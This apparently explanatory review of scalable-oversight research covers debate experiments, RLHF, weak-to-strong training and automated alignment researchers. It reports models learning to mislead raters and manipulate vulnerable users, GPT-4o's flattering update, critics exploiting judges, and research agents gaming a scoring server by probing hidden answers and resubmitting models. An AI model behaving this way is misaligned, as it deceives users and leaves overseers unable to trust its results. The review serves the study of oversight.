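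Two other features of the experiment make its result less certain. People who read a debate earned an average of £16.93 an hour, compared with £11.48 for those who questioned a consultant, and this difference may have affected how carefully they worked. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves, from sources such as NASA, without asking experts in each field to check them, so a few may be wrong or ambiguous.

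Results for model judges were mixed. Of five commercial models that judged without instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 became significantly more accurate, rising from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85 to 79 per cent after debate and from 84 to 77 per cent after consultancy, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two methods. Three small open models became less accurate after debate, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72 to 48 per cent.

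The commercial models had probably learned many of the answers from their training data, so debate gave them little new information. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies a fact the judge lacks, and less when the judge must give up a belief. That would also explain why debate has worked so well in hidden-text experiments.

### What the judge already believes

To study beliefs, Carro and colleagues first asked each person a more general question, such as whether anyone had developed aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. After a debate, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20 to 44 per cent among people who had got the general question wrong, and from 62 to 70 per cent among those who had got it right. The groups were too small for either change to be statistically significant on its own, but people with false beliefs at least did not become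 more entrenched in them.

Claude Sonnet 4 did something closer to digging in. The researchers instructed it to hold either a true or a false general belief, then measured its accuracy on the specific questions before and after each method:

| Belief given to the judge | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91% → 93% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13% → 8% | 11% → 21% |

After a debate, the judge was slightly more likely to answer in line with its initial belief. A debate always includes an argument for that belief, so a biased judge can accept it and dismiss the other. In consultancy, accuracy moved towards 50 per cent both on questions where the judge's initial belief was right and on those where it was wrong, as it would if the judge often deferred to a consultant that was wrong half the time. Averaging over the two groups of questions hides these changes because they nearly cancel out.

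The model may just have been following its instructions, which were to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. Other models responded differently. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, when given false beliefs, improved from 4 to 20 per cent after debate.

In an earlier 2025 study, Salman Rahman and colleagues examined prior beliefs using claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people tend to have firmer opinions. They compared debate directly with consultancy and found that debate did better. According to Carro and colleagues, participants in that study gained less from debate than participants in their own, but also started with higher accuracy.

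A judge may also start with a belief about the AI. In the *Confirmation bias* experiment, researchers told 192 people that a model was right most of the time but not always. Each person answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's first answer was right on three of the four. People scored about 55 per cent alone and 71 per cent after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75 per cent by accepting its first answer every time.

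Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers, which amounts to a debate with one round. They scored 73 per cent and the others 69 per cent, but their improvement over their unaided answers was not significantly larger than the other group's. They were, however, more accurate on the questions that the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, too, judges who heard both sides caught more of the AI's mistakes.

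The same paper casts doubt on Bowman and colleagues' finding that people with a chat assistant outperformed the assistant alone. On the examination questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the gain may therefore have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the assistant's. That strategy requires no ability to spot a bad argument, and it stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question its users can. But people may also have exchanged more messages about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.

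### Rewarding the AI for telling the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Current models usually choose the right answer, so a judge who believes everything they say will be very accurate while overseeing nothing. They propose to measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They call this the agent score difference (ASD):

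$$\text{ASD} = \log p_T - \log p_F.$$

To calculate the ASD, researchers run each question twice. In one run the AI argues for the true answer, and $p_T$ is the probability the judge then gives that answer. In the other run the AI argues for a false answer, and $p_F$ is the probability the judge then gives that false answer. If $p_T$ is 0.8 and $p_F$ is 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29.

The measure resolves the ambiguity in the earlier example. A judge who accepts 80 per cent of a consultant's answers, right or wrong, gives an ASD of $\log 0.8 - \log 0.8 = 0$, and a judge who believes everything also gives zero. How often the consultant argues for the truth does not affect the result, because the calculation always uses one honest run and one dishonest run. A debate in which the judge believes the honest side with probability 0.76 and the dishonest side with probability 0.24 gives about 1.15.

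Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 primary-school mathematics problems, with the small model GPT-4o mini as the judge. For these results they used a variant of the score that works out as twice the difference between the two probabilities. Halving their scores gives the number of percentage points by which the judge believed a truthful AI more than a lying one:

| Method | Advantage of telling the truth (percentage points) |
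|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 68 to 71 |
| Judge answers alone | 62 |
| One argument, no questions | 61 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 14 to 18 |

In the second row the AI has no influence on the judge, so its advantage depends only on how often the judge already favours the right answer. Debate leads consultancy by more than 50 points, but it leads a judge working alone by only 7 to 9. Researchers therefore still need to choose a sensible baseline, even with a better measure. Consultancy did much worse than a single argument without questions, and the researchers suspect that conversation made this judge easier to manipulate. The experiment used one weak judge and simple problems, so it is mainly a demonstration of the method.

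The measure assumes that models asked to argue for falsehoods will do so as well as a deceptive system would. Models that concede or argue weakly will raise the score. The measure is also an average, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that one piece of vulnerable code could do great damage if it got past the judge. They suggest also looking at the questions on which a method does worst.

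### Judges far weaker than the system

In the hidden-text experiments, the judge cannot see the story but could easily understand it. Someone overseeing a system far more capable than they are might be unable to follow its reasoning even with all the documents in front of them. Some experiments also give the judge a tool that confirms that quotations are genuine, but no comparable tool can confirm a claim about what a new drug will do in ten years. Kenton and colleagues consider it a key uncertainty whether people could follow and judge a far more capable system's arguments.

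The results for the weakest judges are concerning. Gemma 7B did worse after debates than on its own when nothing was hidden, Qwen3-4B got no benefit from a critic, and Gemma-3-4B lost 25 points. Debate may help only when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters. The people in Carro and colleagues' experiment probably knew less than any of the commercial models and still improved, but their questions depended on single facts, such as the existence of Concorde, that a judge can learn from one sentence.

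Akbir Khan and colleagues defended hidden texts as a deliberate first approximation. A proper test needs debaters clearly more capable than the judge and a judge capable enough to follow them. In early 2024 no pair of models met both requirements, because anything weaker than GPT-4 judged badly and nothing was much stronger than GPT-4. Hiding a text created the gap artificially. One of the researchers also said it would be evidence against debate if GPT-4 judged debates between its successors, with nothing hidden, and did not improve on questions that the successors answered much better.

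This is a good defence because it treats the early results as provisional and includes a way to test them. The experiment with critics is the closest to that test so far. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent of the logic puzzles and its judge solved only 12.5 per cent, yet adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts by 14 points. So debate can help even when the judge is much weaker than the model it is judging. But the judge could check a proposed solution against the examples that come with each puzzle, which is much easier than finding the solution. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about problems where the judge can't check solutions either.

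Defenders can also point out that in Akbir Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which suggests that debate might keep working as models improve. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker version of this trend on hidden-text tasks, and little difference between debaters on tasks with nothing hidden. The trend also comes from models that researchers had only instructed to argue. Training with debate would reward models for winning, and they might find ways to persuade a judge that do not depend on being right.

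## Systems trained on their evaluators' approval

Unlike the debaters in most of these experiments, commercial chatbots have training in how to win over a judge, because developers train them partly on people's ratings. Having people rate millions of answers would cost too much, so developers collect a sample of ratings and use it to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate other answers. They then adjust the chatbot to give answers with high predicted ratings more often. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

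Nothing in this procedure checks whether an answer is right. As Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out, busy raters miss subtle errors, and the reward model inherits their weaknesses. Suppose that a share *c* of the system's answers are correct, and that raters approve a share *t* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. The approval rate is

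$$A = c \times t + (1-c) \times f.$$

If *c* is 0.50, *t* is 0.70 and *f* is 0.40, raters approve 55 per cent of answers. If training then makes wrong answers more convincing, so that *f* rises to 0.65, approval rises to 67.5 per cent while accuracy stays at 50 per cent. With *f* still at 0.40, accuracy would have to rise to about 92 per cent to produce the same approval.

Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds only *t* − *f*, or 0.3 points, to a system's approval rate, where *t* and *f* are the rates at which raters approve right and wrong answers. Each extra point of *f* adds 1 − *c*, or 0.5 points, where *c* is the system's accuracy. A system therefore gains less approval from being right when raters are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

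### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would produce a misleading model by accident, since earlier researchers had built such models on purpose. They used two small open models. One answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs.

The raters were 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes with the passage and the argument, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The raters earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

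| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. In the second row, raters did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs after the models were trained than before, so they had not become careless. When the researchers rewarded the models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled raters far less.

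Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment but came to dispute it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found in the code that the reward model had scored arguments without being given the passages they were about. The model in training was given only the start of each passage, which in 86 to 88 per cent of cases was not enough to settle the question. Under these conditions, a model can learn very little except how to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward rose.

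They blame the original result entirely on the missing text, but their follow-up doesn't support that. When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, yet its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The new model or the new instructions must therefore have been enough to remove the effect, which makes the original finding look fragile, though for a different reason from the one they give.

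Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed reward was part of the design, because real raters also lack time and information. That is reasonable to study, but their paper had not mentioned it. The critics did not repeat the human ratings or the other two versions of the experiment. The programming result is the least affected, since only about a third of the problems were cut short, but it also has the weakest statistics, with ten raters and a P value of 0.049 for the rise in their error rate. The experiment is reasonable evidence that approval and correctness can diverge in training, but poor evidence of how much they diverge in commercial models.

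### Feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger and say it has already appeared in products trained on users' feedback. In an earlier study co-written by one of them, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), models trained on ratings from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. At that rate, a developer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 13 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

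*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that satisfaction rose while honesty fell. After training on feedback, the share of a model's responses that got the top rating rose sharply, to more than 80 per cent, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language also became more common in a simulated marketplace.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's checks had failed.

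The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI had also given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

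The user test was a poor check on this update. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured what the training had just begun to reward. In the What Works Clearinghouse's terms, the test was overaligned with the training. The expert testers used a different standard, though only informally.

OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

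Because this was an incident and not an experiment, nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and thought ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. The flattery was fairly easy to notice, and OpenAI caught it within days. Users would take much longer to notice an update that made wrong technical answers more convincing.

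### Training with debate

Debate might make it harder for a system to win approval with a wrong answer, because a second system benefits from exposing the mistake. Early attempts to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first success, on questions about a text. A developer also needs to know whether training with debate improves the answers the system gives by itself.

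*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at Google DeepMind. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better, and RLAIF is the version of RLHF in which an AI judge replaces the human raters. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with a smaller, fixed model judging whether each answer was correct. The judge saw only the solution in the standard condition, while in the debate condition it also saw a critique written by the model being trained. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

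Under standard training, the judge's approval kept rising while its verdicts became less and less related to the truth. The solver's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy reached a plateau and stayed there. The best accuracy was 72.6 per cent with standard training, 74.7 with debate and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the possible improvement that debate achieved:

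$$\text{PGR} = \frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45.$$

That 45 per cent amounts to only 2 percentage points of accuracy. It is also imprecise, because the denominator is small. If debate's true peak were 73.7 per cent, the bottom of its 95 per cent interval, the PGR would fall to about 23 per cent. Even that interval is too narrow, because the researchers treated repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

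Comparing the peaks favors standard training, though, because the researchers found each peak by looking at the correct answers. A developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop and would probably train past the peak. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues rightly consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak.

Debate worked only with a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs without one, the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers. The main runs capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words. The researchers think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, but they acknowledge that a cap may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

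Other plausible ways to help the judge failed. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions than when it saw one, and asking for numbered steps lowered the peak accuracy. When the researchers weakened the judge, the solver exploited it sooner under standard training, but letting the solver reply to the critique made up for much of the weakness.

### When critics exploit the judge

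Lennie Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with an open model, Qwen3-30B, and a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose during debate training, but the critic learned to persuade the judge with unfounded criticism, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the two experiments' results differ partly because the Qwen model could already solve most of its easier problems. Wells and colleagues also limited how long the model could reason.

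Solutions improved while the judge got worse, and the approval formula suggests how this can happen. If the critic persuades the judge to reject nearly everything, *t* and *f* both fall, but training still favours correct solutions as long as *t* is larger than *f*. For example, a judge that approves 20 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones is a poor guide to whether a given solution is correct, but training on its approval still rewards correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

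How much this matters depends on what the debate is for. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they would discard the critic after training and release only the solver. They compare the critic to a defence attorney and accept that it may argue a weak case as hard as possible, as long as the solver ends up giving good answers. But the critics in their runs also resorted to crude pressure on the judge, which worries them. Anyone who kept the debate running to check the system's work in use would need the critics to be honest or the judge to be hard to fool.

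Making the critic more truthful may not be enough. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved slowly, even though the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions well. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or voted too erratically, for the critic to learn from it.

Carro and colleagues tested groups of judges, which some theorists have proposed as a defence against exploitation. Weighted voting raised people's accuracy after a debate from 46 to 65 per cent, but no arrangement significantly helped groups of AI judges. Nobody had trained the debaters to persuade these groups, so the experiment can't show whether a group would be harder to exploit.

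### Measuring the judge again after training

When developers train an AI system on its evaluators' approval, the system adapts to those evaluators, and each mistake they approve makes similar mistakes more likely. In education, by contrast, a pupil with an AI tutor adapts to the tutor, which does not make the examiner worse at marking.

A judge's accuracy therefore depends on whose answers it is judging. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, raters were right about 69 per cent of the time before the model was trained and 54 per cent afterwards. A developer who relied on the earlier figure would have overestimated how well the raters could judge the trained model. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make errors that do not resemble human ones, so experience with people's mistakes may not help judges much.

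Developers can measure the judge again after training, using new problems with known answers. Good results would be only indirect evidence about problems nobody can check, but a judge that did badly would probably do badly on those too. Kenton and colleagues found that what a model learned from an AI judge's approval transferred to new problems better than what it learned from correct answers. They tentatively suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

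Approval can exceed accuracy by the most on hard problems. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time, the gap can be at most 5 percentage points, but if it is right 40 per cent of the time, the gap can reach 60. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses this limit to predict where AI judges are most vulnerable. Zhou found the same pattern without any training, in programming and competition mathematics, when a judge picked the answer it rated highest from several. A developer who tries many versions of a model and releases the one that judges like best makes a similar selection.

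## An automated research result that did not transfer to a production model

Debate is meant to improve a weak judge's verdicts, whereas weak-to-strong training uses those verdicts as labels, mistakes included, and relies on the stronger model to do better than the labels it learns from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) proposed this method as a way to study, with existing models, how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

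A small model stands in for the human supervisor. Researchers train it on correct answers and then have it label new questions, which it sometimes gets wrong. They train a larger model, the student, on those labels, and train a copy of the larger model on the correct answers to measure how well it can do with full supervision. The student would copy the supervisor's mistakes if it only imitated the labels, but it has already learned a great deal from its original training, so imperfect labels may be enough to show it what the task is.

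Researchers usually report the result as a performance gap recovered (PGR), as Kenton and colleagues did for debate training, but here the starting point is the weak supervisor's own score:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{fully supervised model} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, the fully supervised model 80 per cent and the student 79.4 per cent, the PGR is (79.4 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.97. A student only as accurate as its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

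Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4, trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, typically recovered about half of the performance gap on language tasks, but only about 10% on the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The second result is more worrying because training on human feedback depends on reward models.

### Dividing by a small gap

In the example above, an error of one percentage point in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 1/20, or 0.05. If the fully supervised model had scored 64 per cent instead of 80, the gap would be four points and the same error would change the PGR by 0.25. Errors in the other two scores add to the uncertainty.

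Real gaps can be much smaller than four points. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose the better of two chatbot replies and reported PGRs as extreme as 1,537.5 and −1,315.4 per cent. Dividing a gain of 1.23 points by a gap of 0.08 points would produce the first figure. They also report plain differences in accuracy, which are easier to interpret when the gap is tiny.

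The fully supervised model isn't a true upper limit, because a weak supervisor may have information that the stronger model lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that student models gained less the more they resembled their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models. A performance gap recovered (PGR) score therefore describes the particular pair of models tested.

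A PGR also describes performance on only one set of questions. The student with a PGR of 1,537.5 per cent did slightly worse than its weak supervisor on another dataset about harmless replies. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that, in an image-recognition experiment, students did worse than their supervisors on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption when the supervisor had learned from a different sort of image.

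### Nine AI researchers and a hidden answer key

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents search for a training method with the highest possible PGR. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. Both had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The training questions came from two human-preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test used other questions from those datasets and some from two benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

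Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days (800 agent-hours) for about $18,000. The comparison doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person, since two people working eight-hour days for a week put in only about 110 hours. The people were also adapting existing methods, while the agents could invent their own. But if the improvement is real, $18,000 is a low price for such a large one.

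Each agent worked separately and posted its findings to a shared forum. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as looking inside the model or changing the weight of training examples. Without these starting points, the agents soon converged on similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that their PGR in that case was almost triple the human result but well short of 0.97.

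The researchers removed the correct answers from the agents' computers. An agent could send predictions to a server as often as it liked and receive a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring in effect turned the test into a tool for choosing between methods, which exposes the best score to the winner's curse.

Some agents exploited the scoring. One trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next generation. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On a test of 1,000 questions with a gap of 20 points, for example, correcting one answer raises the performance gap recovered (PGR) by 0.005, so a sufficiently precise score reveals whether the change was right. Agents did this for the five predictions they were least sure of.

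A limit on submissions would have helped only if it had capped them at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully.

In mathematics and programming, the agents found ways to score well without learning from the supervisor. The mathematics task was to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, and one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, or grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them and learned which group was more often right. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove such patterns beforehand but did not predict any of these shortcuts. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used them.

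Some of the shortcuts also worked on the harder mathematics and programming questions that the researchers had set aside for testing. A new test can therefore fail to expose a shortcut if its questions share the pattern that the shortcut exploits. For this reason, the researchers ran the main search on chatbot replies, where they thought cheating was hardest, and kept mathematics and programming for checking the best results from that search.

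### Which method worked where

The checks involved three methods, and none of them went through every test:

| Method | Chatbot replies | Mathematics | Programming | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 | Not tried |
| Second-best method | Not stated | 0.75 | Worse than no method | Not tried |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Not reported | Not reported | +0.5 points, within noise |

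The first three columns of results are PGRs. The researchers could adjust each method's settings for mathematics and programming but could not change the method itself. The best method's PGR of 0.47 on programming was still about double the best human-tuned result, so luck in the original search can't be the main reason for its success. The second-best method relied on what the student could already do without training, and the student could do much less in programming than in mathematics.

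Anthropic ran the production test on Claude Sonnet 4, using its own training systems and a dataset of preferences about helpful replies. Its summary says it tried the agents' "most effective method", but the technical report identifies the method as EM posterior, which had scored 0.78 in the original search. The method that reached 0.97 has no reported result on a production model.

EM posterior uses the student's own opinions to correct the supervisor's labels. The researchers ask the untrained student which of two replies is better, phrasing the question in several ways and presenting the replies in both orders. They also estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example. Suppose the supervisor prefers reply A and is right 70 per cent of the time, while the student gives A only a 20 per cent chance of being better. If their errors are independent, Bayes' rule combines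 the two:

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.37.$$

The corrected label favours B. After training on the corrected labels, the student makes better predictions, which the method uses to correct the labels again.

If the student gives A a 50 per cent chance, the same calculation returns 0.70, which leaves the supervisor's label unchanged. Something like this seems to have happened with Sonnet 4, whose preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels.

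Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge. They had asked it only for a one-letter answer, and they suggest letting it reason first or scoring the full replies. This explanation is reasonable because it can be tested. Until someone tests it, it has much the same standing as the claim that a school programme failed because teachers delivered it badly. The failure is also weak evidence about the other methods, since Anthropic tried only one. Wen and colleagues conclude more broadly that their agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data on which the agents found them.

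### Ten studies with one shared assumption

A developer deciding whether to release an advanced model would have to combine many results of this kind into one estimate of risk, which Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute call an overall safety assessment. In a May 2026 paper, they argue that AI systems doing the research could produce an assessment that is convincing but badly wrong, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

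Part of the problem is that every result comes from a proxy. PGR gives the agents a clear target, but someone still has to judge whether one small Qwen model supervising another is a good guide to people supervising a system far more capable than they are. Bowkis and colleagues expect such judgements to contain systematic errors, and they think the danger will grow once AI agents design the measures as well as optimise them, because a flaw in a measure affects all the research that uses it.

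The assessment can also be wrong when every study in it is sound. In Bowkis and colleagues' example, ten papers each provide evidence that a new model is not secretly pursuing its own goals, but all ten rely on the same theory of how such models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could be misleading. Treating them as independent evidence would make the developer far too confident.

The formula for the standard error of an average shows how much this can matter. Suppose each of *n* studies estimates the same quantity with standard error σ, and the errors of any two studies have correlation ρ. The standard error of their average is

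$$SE = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

The average of ten studies, each with a standard error of 0.10, has a standard error of 0.032 if their errors are independent and about 0.074 if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The ten correlated studies therefore give a less precise average than two independent ones would. Adding more studies of the same kind would hardly help, because with a correlation of 0.5 the standard error cannot fall below 0.071.

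Suppose the studies estimate how often a model misbehaves, and their errors follow a normal curve. The average estimate would be at least 0.10 too low about once in 1,300 times if the errors were independent, but about once in 11 times if they were correlated. A developer who wrongly assumed independence would think a dangerous underestimate was very unlikely.

In practice, nobody knows how correlated the studies' errors are. The AIs doing the research may be copies of the same model, the people who review their work share biases, and studies often use the same methods. The correlation can also change suddenly. For example, if a model learned to influence its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't might fail at once. A developer could ask an AI agent to select a few key studies and check those carefully, but would then have to trust the agent's selection.

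Debate and similar methods don't solve this problem. They break a large claim into smaller ones that a person can check, and the answers are easy to combine if each is either true or false. But a safety assessment has to combine probabilities whose errors are related in ways that may be unknown.

Human researchers share assumptions too, and Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how much more correlated AI research would be. But copies of one model would plausibly reason in similar ways, and the agents in the April study converged on similar ideas until the researchers gave them different starting points. Bowkis and colleagues suggest, among other things, testing agents on sets of related events with known outcomes to see whether they can combine correlated evidence correctly.

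### Letting benchmarks decide

In another Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner avoid relying on human approval. They accept that automated research can be dangerous where people's judgement is unreliable, but point out that public benchmarks already measure many kinds of bad behaviour. An agent trying to fix one of these has to improve the benchmark scores, and it gains nothing by persuading a reviewer.

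The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, revealing private information and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training, and a typical search involved more than 150.

A method's score on a benchmark is its improvement over the untrained model divided by the largest improvement possible. This resembles performance gap recovered (PGR) but is more stable, because the researchers excluded benchmarks on which the untrained model scored 0.9 or more out of 1. An error of 0.01 in a benchmark result can therefore change the method's score by no more than about 0.10. The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, so it is zero if the method fails to improve on even one of them.

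The researchers also closed some of the loopholes from April. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and never saw the test questions. A separate AI monitor read their code before training began. A later check still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

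The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking. Anthropic also compared these methods with ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. Six people's ideas for reducing deception closed 20 per cent of the gap on average, against 82 per cent for the agents' best method in the main run. But the people had at most eight hours per idea and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the average of six ideas is bound to look worse than the best of more than 150. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison.

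### How the fixes held up

For each failure, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Some hidden benchmarks were much less demanding than others. For prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions embedded in the material it is reading, the hidden benchmark tested the model in a new setting where it used software tools. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark used different games from the same collection.

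Petri was a stricter test. In this tool, one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the conversation. The agents had not optimised their methods for Petri in these searches, and the researchers did not use it to choose the winning methods. Those methods improved behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length.

For two failures, Chen and colleagues also ran Petri on methods from lower down the rankings. Its scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

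| Method's position in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking did much better than those at the bottom, but those at the top did almost no better than those in the middle. Higher benchmark scores may have stopped reflecting safer behaviour beyond some point. However, with only four methods per failure, the differences near the top are too small to rule out a slow continued improvement.

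Using several benchmarks was essential. When the agents optimised for a single test of prompt injection, their best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that test. On two other prompt-injection tests it closed −11.9 per cent, meaning it made the model worse, and 2.0 per cent. The researchers repeated the experiment with three separate tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The best method for each test improved results on that test but, on average, hardly changed them on tests it had not been optimised on.

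Part of the reason is that a model can score well on a jailbreak test by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that did this. In a larger search covering ten types of harm at once, the best acceptable method scored 21.6, while a method that refused too many harmless requests scored 48.0.

Their check for other kinds of damage was weaker. It rejected a method only if the model clearly got worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and it could miss a fall of 11 points or more. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these falls could be due to chance, but all ten are hard to explain that way, even though some of the comparisons share an untrained model. Some of the safety gains probably came with a loss of usefulness.

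The evidence from the different tests is also less independent than it looks. Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, invented Petri's scenarios and graded the answers, and language models graded some of the benchmarks too. If Claude models tend to overlook the same kind of deception, a method that leaves it in place could pass every stage. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this kind of correlated error, and using models from other developers as graders would be a fairly easy way to look for it.

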